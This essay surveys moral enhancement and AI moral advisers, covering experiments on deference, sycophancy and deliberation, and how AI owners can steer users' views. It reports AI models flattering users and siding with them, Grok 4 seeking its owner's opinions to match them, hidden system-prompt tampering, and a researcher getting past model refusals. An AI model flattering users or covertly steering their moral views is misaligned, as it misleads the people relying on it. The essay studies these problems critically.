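In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas started from people's disagreement about which motives are good. Some admire sympathy and others admire correct reasoning, and a good judge needs different motives from a good parent. He therefore looked for emotions that interfere with both sympathy and reasoning, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. He argued that weakening such an emotion would sometimes be an improvement under any plausible moral theory. He defended only a narrow case, in which a man called Smith freely takes a pill for the best of reasons and it has no side effects.

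Better motives in one person can make other people behave worse. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who have agreed to limit their catch. Jim cares only about his own payoff. If he knows that Jack will overfish, he keeps to the limit, because that gets him 5 instead of 1. If he knows that Jack will keep his word, he cheats, because that gets him 11 instead of 10. With slightly different payoffs, Jack's honesty would make Jim more honest, and Douglas doubts that moral enhancement would increase cheating overall.

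Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a much bolder case in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. In *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), they write that people care most about the near future and those close to them, and can't respond adequately to the suffering of large groups. Meanwhile, technology allows ever smaller groups to kill millions. It is also easier to harm than to help. As they point out in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many.

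Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, by biological means if education isn't enough. Because one terrorist with a virus could cause a catastrophe, they wrote in 2008 that there would be strong reasons to make safe moral enhancement compulsory. They also admitted that the techniques were not imminent and might come too late.

### Freedom, balance and power

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), John Harris takes his main objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must. He also thinks that biological treatment is mostly unnecessary, because racism usually involves false beliefs and has been greatly reduced by education, law and public disapproval. A drug that weakens hatred might also weaken the hatred people rightly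 feel for someone who tortures their family.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement doesn't threaten freedom on either main account of it. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine their choices, a treatment that only leads them to do what they think is right more often doesn't make them less free. If free choices have no such causes, no treatment can fully control them. They add that people who find murder unthinkable are no less free than murderers. Persson and Savulescu also imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents only the most atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that protecting the victims justifies this restriction.

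Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks this reply overlooks the power some people would have over others. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time, and everyone living under the God Machine is unfree for the same reason. This seems a better objection than Harris's, since it explains what is wrong with compulsory treatment without implying that saints lack freedom. It doesn't apply to Smith, who chose the pill himself.

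Nicholas Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, argues that good judgment combines several abilities, such as empathy, reasoning and the commitment to act, and worries that a treatment would probably strengthen one of them without the others. Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, describes two of Agar's examples. In one, a mother who feels too much for her own child steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for the child's education. In the other, a person becomes a terrorist because of an exceptional ability to follow moral arguments and act on them. People who fear that long reflection leads to extreme conclusions have much the same worry.

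Drake replies that empathy can be well above normal without being excessive. Archbishop Desmond Tutu had extraordinary empathy, and it seems to have improved his judgment. Drake also doubts that normal judgment is a safe standard. A parent who spends an extra $40,000 to send a child to MIT instead of Penn State could have used the money to vaccinate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa, at $14.21 each. But this example persuades only people who judge parents largely by the consequences of their choices. A Confucian might see the same parent as properly devoted. Agar and Drake can't settle how much empathy is too much until they agree on what parents owe to strangers.

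Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, considers what it would take to morally enhance a whole society. Terrorists wouldn't volunteer for treatment, so a government might have to put drugs in the drinking water. If some citizens were then measurably better than others, they could claim more than an equal say in politics. A dictator could use even a fraudulent science of enhancement to pass as morally superior.

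Moral enhancement also raises the problem of where to start. The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) observes that if flawed people write the rules for enhancement, the rules will share their flaws, but enhancing people before anyone has written rules would be hasty. Sparrow adds that a society with institutions good enough to be trusted with the technology probably wouldn't need it. Dai's worry about flawed humans overseeing their own correction is very similar.

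### Whether enhancement can be neutral

Even traits that nearly everyone praises suit some ways of life better than others. Sparrow's examples include a monk who can no longer accept a life of contemplation because the world is so unjust, and a judge who acquits a guilty defendant out of empathy. Cultures also differ in whether they admire rugged individualism or compassion. In the opening model, making everyone more altruistic would raise s, the share of influence, for views that value concern for strangers and lower it for their rivals.

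One reply is to improve people's capacity for judgment without telling them what to conclude. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) adapt John Rawls's early account of a competent moral judge, whom Rawls defined by abilities rather than opinions. They propose six targets. The objections in the table come from views in earlier sections.

| Target | What would improve | Who might object |
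|---|---|---|
| Logical competence | People notice when their judgments conflict | Hardly anyone |
| Conceptual understanding | People know what they mean by "killing" or "justice" | Followers of MacIntyre, if the standard of clarity comes from outside their tradition |
| Empirical competence | People get the facts right | Hardly anyone |
| Openness to revision | People change their minds when they find a serious flaw | Believers, where the question is one that God has answered |
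| Empathy | People understand how others feel | People who think that duty should guide judgment and feelings distort it |
| Less bias | People ignore what is morally irrelevant | Anyone who thinks that the supposed bias is a real duty |

Logic comes closest to being neutral. Suppose someone believes that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, that their favorite politician is slightly corrupt, and that this politician deserves no punishment. Logic shows that they must give up one of these beliefs, but not which one, so strict and lenient people can use it equally well.

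Bias is the hardest case. Schaefer and Savulescu accept that their approach needs some moral commitments, for instance about which considerations are clearly irrelevant, but call these minimal. That description is fair for race but much less fair for kinship, nationality or species, because treating a preference for one's own child as a bias takes a side in the dispute between Agar and Drake.

Schaefer and Savulescu also discuss the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that a good procedure can't make up for bad starting points. They claim only that the six capacities generally make people more reliable, and accept that someone with all six could still be unreliable.

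### What the drugs did

For a while, oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, looked like a promising drug for moral enhancement. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and his colleagues had men play an investment game after inhaling either oxytocin or a placebo. Thirteen of the 29 men who took oxytocin entrusted all their money to a stranger, compared with six of the 29 who took the placebo.

Later experiments suggested that the effect depends on who the other person is. Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues put men into groups of three and let them keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it to both help their group and hurt a rival one. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods* reports that, across three experiments, the men who took oxytocin showed more trust and generosity toward their own group but no more hostility toward the other. In a study De Dreu's team published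 in 2011, Dutch men who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice one man to save five people when the man had a Dutch name than when he had a foreign one.

The review *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more and doesn't change how they feel about others. But *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions an experiment in which it increased empathy for outsiders in pain. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, people played a game where the recipient could refuse their offer. Those whose own oxytocin had risen offered members of their group $5.24 on average and outsiders $5.25, while the rest offered their group $5.29 and outsiders $4.98. When the recipient couldn't refuse, however,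 both favored their own group.

Researchers have also come to doubt the original effect on trust. In a similar experiment, oxytocin had made people more willing to hand over confidential information in an unsealed envelope. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues twice failed to repeat that result (*Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, 2015). They could rule out a large effect but not a small one. In 2020, a team that included one of Kosfeld's co-authors repeated the investment game with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust.

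Studies of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, raise the question of whose morality sets the standard even more directly. In 2010, Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave a small group of volunteers a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram in one session and a placebo in another. On citalopram, which raises serotonin, the volunteers were more likely to reject harming one person to save several when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. Someone who believes in strict duties could call this an improvement, but a utilitarian would call it a mistake. The volunteers were also less likely to turn down unfair offers of money, which could mean they were more forgiving or cared less about justice. In the second case, the drug weakened one of the two traits that Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen.

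In a larger 2015 study by Crockett's team, people on citalopram paid about 73 pence per electric shock to spare a stranger, compared with about 44 pence for those on a placebo. Most moral views would approve of that. But these were single doses in a laboratory, and Crockett had warned in 2014 that serotonin affects many other things, including sleep and appetite, so a drug that changes it can't act on moral behavior alone.

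Sparrow doubts that such effects count as moral enhancement. Whiskey can give people the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy can make them more compassionate, but neither helps them recognize when courage or compassion is called for. The biology therefore gives little support to the idea of a treatment that every moral view would welcome. Even if the effects are real, people with different moral views would disagree about which of them are improvements.

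### From drugs to advisers

Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015 that AI could do some of this work instead. Their "moral AI" would watch for conditions that impair judgment, such as lack of sleep. It would also help people keep to moral goals like giving to charity, ask them questions before a difficult choice, and advise them based on their own values.

Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu developed the last of these functions in 2018 as the "artificial moral adviser". They modeled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. The user supplies the moral principles, and the adviser applies them to far more information than a person could handle. For example, someone who wants to avoid cruelty to animals and exploited labor could ask it where to buy a shirt.

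Such an adviser mainly makes people better at achieving their aims, so it would have left Aristotle a slaveholder. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers therefore proposed a Socratic assistant that would question its users' principles. It would ask for evidence, clarify concepts, point out gaps in reasoning and remind users of their limitations, but leave the conclusion to them. It might ask Aristotle whether he would still defend slavery if machines could do the housework. In a passage reprinted by Ethical Psychology, Lara and Deckers also call it reckless to defend even voluntary biological enhancement while so little is known about the biology.

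Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, rejects two other uses of AI. Lara argues that machines that make or correct people's decisions would leave people passive, even if the decisions were good, and that nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice appears, can bypass their reasoning. Lara discusses a proposed companion robot that would use subtle rewards and discouragement to make its owner's attitudes fit Rawls's principles of justice. Lara is more favorable to nudges that only prompt people to stop and think.

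Lara wants the Socratic assistant to be neutral about values, but its design assumes that deciding for oneself is crucial to a good life. The Amish woman who was taught to give up her own will doesn't share that belief. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could work from her principles as they stand, but then it couldn't help her discover that they were wrong. An adviser can't both leave its users' values alone and correct them, so no single design will suit both her and someone who wants their deepest beliefs tested.

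### Arguments and drugs

Many of the objections to moral enhancement also apply to a civilization that reflects on morality. Flawed people would still have to design the process, and honest people could still lose out to cheats. Someone would have to decide which attachments count as biases, and whoever controls the tools would gain power over everyone else.

Harris's objection mostly doesn't carry over to moral reflection, because people can refuse an argument. As Sparrow explains, teachers who give reasons have to be ready to defend them, and a student may change the teacher's mind with a better argument. A drug gives the person taking it no reasons to dispute. This difference would matter even if a lesson and a pill had the same effect on the brain, because the student has a say in the lesson. People can also examine an argument step by step and stop when it starts to lead to a terrible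 conclusion, which makes the unbalanced excesses Agar describes easier to catch but doesn't rule them out.

The difference between arguments and drugs shrinks when the arguer is much more capable than the listener. Children, for example, can't easily refuse what adults teach them. Lara describes AI assistants that learn from a user's past behavior and keep adjusting how choices appear, in ways that nobody can easily inspect. A person can refuse an argument only if they notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and in experiments with today's AI advisers, people often don't notice.

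Refusing an argument also protects only a person's own beliefs. The Amish woman can turn the adviser off, but if everyone else finds it convincing, she will still live under the laws and treaties they adopt. Making reflection voluntary therefore resolves her complaint that it violates her freedom of mind, but not her complaint that her way of life will lose influence.

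## How AI advisers change people's moral judgments

The philosophers who first proposed AI moral advisers hoped that the advisers would help people reason. Experiments suggest that they can, but that people often simply adopt an AI's recommendation or hear their own opinion repeated back.

### Taking the recommendation

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether people respond to an adviser's reasons or only to its verdict. In the first of three studies, 189 British adults considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of selfish or altruistic advice, which they believed came from ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all of it. People who read selfish advice gave answers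 about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the philosopher's advice had no more effect than ChatGPT's.

In the second study, 490 people first chatted with a system called AdviceAI. It gave some of them sensible answers and the rest nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People who got the nonsense rated the system much lower, yet its later advice on a moral dilemma influenced them just as much.

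In the third study, 663 people gave an opinion, and AdviceAI then recommended the selfish choice. One group read plausible reasons for it, while another read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. Both groups' opinions moved about 8 points toward the selfish choice on average, and the reasons made no detectable difference. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and their opinions moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if it does. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five.

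These results don't show that people ignore strong reasons, because the reasons for selfishness may not have been strong. In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice 79. Participants could also have thought of the case for an extra $100 on their own. But the results are a bad sign for MacAskill's early plan for AI moral philosophers, because people can make the final judgment themselves and still make little use of the arguments.

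### Whether the changes last

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that outlast the conversation. They used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts, ten where the harm leads to better results overall and ten where it doesn't. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives separate estimates of how strongly they object to causing harm and how much they care about results.

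In the first experiment, 124 people answered moral dilemmas alone, then discussed each one a week later with a GPT-4o chatbot that reasoned either from strict rules or as a utilitarian. Immediately afterwards, roughly 82 percent of those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot objected to harm more than the average person in the other group, and about 70 percent did two weeks later. Of those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot, about 84 percent were more concerned with results than the average person in the other group immediately afterwards, and about 77 percent were two weeks later.

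People answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their verdicts without changing their general outlook. A second experiment partly addresses this, because its 274 American participants answered questions about 11 proposed policies after the discussions. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's objections to harm, reduced agreement with ten of the policies. These included abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and tougher interrogation of terrorists, so the chatbot seems to have made people wary of new policies in general rather than favoring one party. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. However, these estimates cover only the part of the effect that came through changed moral leanings, which is weaker evidence than a fall in overall support would be.

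In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then secretly argued for a stricter view of acts they rated below 5 on a nine-point scale and a more lenient view of acts they rated above 5. Two weeks later, the average rating had risen from 3.2 to 4.7 where the chatbot argued for strictness and fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency. Participants found this chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion, though someone could notice it and still like the chatbot.

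This study is weaker evidence, partly because it is so small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out. But ratings in their comparison condition began near the middle on average, so the lack of change there is not very reassuring. A better test would have chosen the direction of persuasion at random.

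### Hearing one's own opinion back

In the experiments on lasting change, researchers told the chatbots what to argue for. Without such instructions, chatbots often take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time on average. Reddit readers aren't moral authorities, but they had less reason to please the writer.

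Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so developers who want loyal users have a reason to keep the flattery.

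AI models may flatter some opinions more than others. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate 25 morally ambiguous acts from −5 to +5, with and without a user's rating in the prompt. They measured how much closer the model's answer came to the user's rating when the prompt included it. If a model's usual answer is +1 and it answers −1 after a user suggests −2, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, so the score is 2.

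Across 12,375 answers, the models' answers shifted most consistently toward the views of users who disapproved of the act. When users strongly approved and claimed that everyone agreed, the answers shifted little or shifted away from the users' view. People who condemn others may therefore get agreement more easily than people who excuse them. But the models could reply only with a number, and real users rarely express their moral opinions as numbers.

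In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for advice and gave one argument for an action and one against. The researchers varied some details that should affect the verdict and some that shouldn't.

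| What changed | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The user also talked about the weather | No model's verdict changed noticeably |
| The user added a relevant fact | All the models adjusted, though Claude did so least |
| The same two arguments came in the opposite order | Models reversed their verdict in 13 to 22 percent of cases |
| The arguments came in separate messages instead of one | Models reversed their verdict in 10 to 24 percent of cases |
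| The user said which answer they preferred | Three models moved toward it by 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale on average; Claude did not move significantly |

No model passed every test. The user's opinion had a small effect on average, but models often adapted both their verdicts and their reasons to it. A user who hears a good argument for their own view can't tell that the model would have argued just as well for the opposite one.

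The tests measure consistency, so a model that always gave the same terrible advice would do well on them. Claude resisted users' opinions, but in dilemmas written for AI agents it also hardly responded to new reasons for acting. Humans are not fully consistent either, since the order in which philosophers see moral cases affects their judgments.

Most other tests show even less about how well models reason. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence. All but one tested verdicts, about half had models give reasons, and only three checked whether a model could tell when it needed more information. That ability matters in an adviser because people describing a quarrel usually leave out facts that make them look bad.

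### Advisers that ask questions

A chatbot that asks questions without recommending anything gives people less to defer to. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid or police use of facial recognition, in groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

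A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62 percent of the groups that had reflected with AI scored above the median video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement and made people's opinions slightly more extreme. The benefit of reflecting with AI appeared in groups whose members disagreed.

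During the preparation stage, 30 percent of the people who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by about the same amount in every condition. This suggests that the AI mainly helped people reconsider sooner and did not push them toward its own conclusion.

Li and colleagues used the same language model to lead the reflection and score the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style that people had picked up from it. Checks against a second model and human raters supported the scores. But the study ended with the session, so it can't show whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

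Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, did follow people for longer. They randomly assigned 400 people either to a conversation about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, or to an unrelated conversation of similar length. In the humility conversation, an AI explained the idea and asked participants to apply it to their own situations. These participants' scores on a humility questionnaire rose 0.19 points more than the other group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later. About 14 percent of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4 or 5 percent of the other group.

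That is encouraging, especially since an earlier five-week philosophy course had not reliably increased humility. But people described themselves after a lesson on the benefits of humility, so they may have learned which answers sound humble. A better test would measure whether they respond differently to evidence against their beliefs.

### Writing a statement that a group can accept

AI can also help a group find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, did this in experiments run in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents took part. One language model drafted statements based on the participants' written opinions, and another predicted how strongly participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticized the result, and the system revised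 it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators just over 56 percent of the time.

Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight. This should reassure minorities who fear that the majority will ignore them. But people can endorse the same statement for different reasons, or because it is vague, so their agreement is weak evidence that their values have converged.

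A later paper, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, describes an objection to the system from the critic Volpe, who argues that a machine designed to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them.

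Such representatives could let far more people take part and could be useful for bargaining. But for moral reflection, they have the same drawback that Torges identified in forecasts of idealized values. The people they represent haven't done the thinking that would change their minds.

### Arguing with the other side

CONSIDER, a prototype from Oxford, makes its users face disagreement. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) base it on John Stuart Mill's defense of free debate in *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, arguing with it helps people understand their own view. People can gain these benefits without reaching agreement.

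The user chooses a specific question on a topic such as abortion or war. An AI asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A second AI creates an opponent with its own values and commitments, and a third argues from that position while trying to work out whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Fixing the opponent's values in advance is meant to keep the AI from gradually adopting the user's framing and becoming too easy to defeat. Finally, the system analyzes the conversation, including how much humility the user showed.

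Nobody has yet measured what CONSIDER does to its users. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and identified several risks. Users might argue only to win or become more attached to their original opinion. They might also come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, or adopt the AI's summary of their values as their own.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt the value of an AI opponent. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) measured how well people in discussion groups backed up their moral claims. Groups without AI scored 0.76, groups with a contrarian AI scored only 0.77, and groups with a supportive AI scored 0.86. CONSIDER's opponent may work better than a teammate that mostly disagrees, because it also asks questions and acknowledges the user's reasoning.

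### Deciding which values to support

A personal adviser has to know what to do when its user's values seem to change. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an AI that models both who you are and who you want to be, then gives advice meant to bring you closer to the person you want to be. Suppose you wanted to be a vegetarian, and you ask whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The AI reminds you of your ideal, and you reply that you no longer care about it. The AI may have misunderstood you from the start, you may have changed your mind, or you may just be tempted by the meat.

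An AI adviser may prevent real moral growth if it holds you to your old values, but it may help you make excuses if it accepts whatever you tell it. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and proposes solving it with "co-reasoning". In co-reasoning, the AI asks what has changed, you both have to give reasons, and the AI asks for more explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly motivated. It can challenge you but not overrule you. Taking part in the reasoning and the decision is supposed to protect you from value hijacking, in which the AI's influence replaces your values.

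Lang's proposal is theoretical, and the study by Landes and colleagues suggests a weakness in it. If people accept recommendations without using the reasons, taking part in the conversation may not protect them very well. Asking people to give more justification for sudden changes also favors their established values. Saint Paul, for example, would have had trouble justifying his sudden conversion to such an adviser. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. An adviser that supported Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in. Lang therefore wants the AI to support a person's considered values by default but allow newer ones to replace them.

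### Which moral views gain

Flattery by AI advisers tends to keep moral views at their present share of influence. That suits people who want to preserve their current values, but it is bad for views that depend on winning converts. A farmer who tells a chatbot that chickens don't matter may hear a better defense of that opinion than he could have given himself. The order of arguments can make this worse, because the models gave more weight to whatever came last, and in a real conversation users can keep objecting until they get an answer they like, then stop.

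Deference instead spreads the model's leanings. Suppose 40 percent of a population holds a traditional view of divorce. Each year, half of those who hold it ask an AI about divorce, the AI leans the other way, and one in ten of those who ask permanently adopts its view. After ten years, about 24 percent still hold the traditional view. The real rates are unknown, but the direction of the change would depend on the model. If newer models lean toward Western opinion on divorce, abortion and sexuality, as the model Vicario and colleagues tested did, deference favors liberal views over traditional Catholic or Muslim ones.

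People have always deferred to priests, teachers and friends on moral questions, but those advisers disagree and so influence people in different directions. A few AI models with similar leanings could shift the moral judgments of hundreds of millions of people in the same direction, even if the models' owners never intended it.

Tools that only ask questions seem less likely to spread a particular conclusion, but they aren't neutral. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that CONSIDER is based on liberal ideas about individual autonomy and open debate, and that it may be counterproductive where people understand moral authority differently. Mahjabin and Baten count greater willingness to revise one's beliefs as an improvement, but many religious believers would not.

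Flattery and deference probably affect different people. A model is more likely to repeat an opinion back to someone who states it firmly, and more likely to give its own view to someone who asks an open question. A religious tradition could then keep its committed members and still lose undecided people, including many of its children. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 percent of teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations.

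## Who controls the tools people reason with

Flattery and deference can shift a society's moral views without anyone intending it. But the people who own an AI system, and the governments with power over them, can also steer those views deliberately. Capture means steering deliberation toward the conclusions favored by whoever controls it.

### How to capture a deliberation

Suppose governments hold a worldwide deliberation on a treaty to divide up the resources beyond the solar system. Billions of citizens discuss it with the same AI adviser. The official who runs the adviser wants a rule that whoever reaches a star first may keep it.

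The official could start with the training data. An adviser trained mostly on texts that treat first possession as the natural basis of property will argue better for the rule than against it. The official could also influence the written principles that developers train the model to follow. A harmless-sounding principle such as "Respect people who take risks to create wealth" would favor the rule. The official could also change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. Anyone with access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

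The official can also shape the process around the adviser by asking citizens how to reward settlers instead of who owns the stars, or by inviting space companies but nobody to speak for future generations. Finally, someone has to decide when the deliberation ends. If support for the rule drifts between 45 and 55 percent from month to month, an official who can end it at any time can wait until the majority agrees with them.

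None of these steps requires a lie, and each can be small. Small tilts matter because so many people use the same model. If a million human advisers each won over 1 percent of their 300 clients, and were as likely to lean one way as the other, the net shift would typically be about 3,000 people. A single model that won over 1 percent of the same 300 million people would move 3 million in one direction. If it won over 1 percent of the remaining opponents every year, about 40 percent of the original opponents would have changed their minds after 50 years.

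### Grok's instructions

A few lines of hidden text can change what a chatbot tells its users. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an unauthorized change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. SpaceDaily reported that the company promised to publish its system prompts and monitor Grok around the clock.

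In July, after Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", xAI itself changed Grok's instructions. PolitiFact reports that the new instructions were to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days, Grok was repeating antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). *The New York Times* later asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times. Grok's answers shifted to the political right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

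Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes deferred to its owner without being instructed to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could match the company's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's statement that this was not the policy it wanted for "a truth-seeking AI". An owner who speaks often in public may therefore influence a model without trying to.

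By late 2026, the evidence on models' political leanings was more mixed. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes an October test in which the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT the Democrat 97 percent of the time. But *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports a June test by the *Washington Post* in which Grok still gave left-leaning arguments more often.

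Convovo's results are strong evidence of bias but weak evidence of capture, because the models may simply have found different sources. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused to choose in 441 of the 479 races. Yet Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) mentions that the researchers found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of the requests to Grok. OpenAI objected that the test used its service for developers, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the lead researcher got around such refusals with simple prompts.

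### Official and corporate principles

China's government openly decides which values AI should express. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. To comply, a 2024 technical standard said, developers had to sample each source of training data and reject any with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful content. They also had to show that the model refused at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. The model could refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set, which covered subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company couldn't comply by making its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

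The United States has taken a narrower approach. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the bias it forbids. This definition of neutrality is not very neutral, because it singles out one side's ideas.

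The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to add the two principles to their contracting policies and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy issued its own guidance under the same title in May 2026. The OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for checking existing contracts only weakly. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain two.

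Anthropic chose Claude's principles itself and published them. Its constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few very serious cases. One rule forbids Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself.

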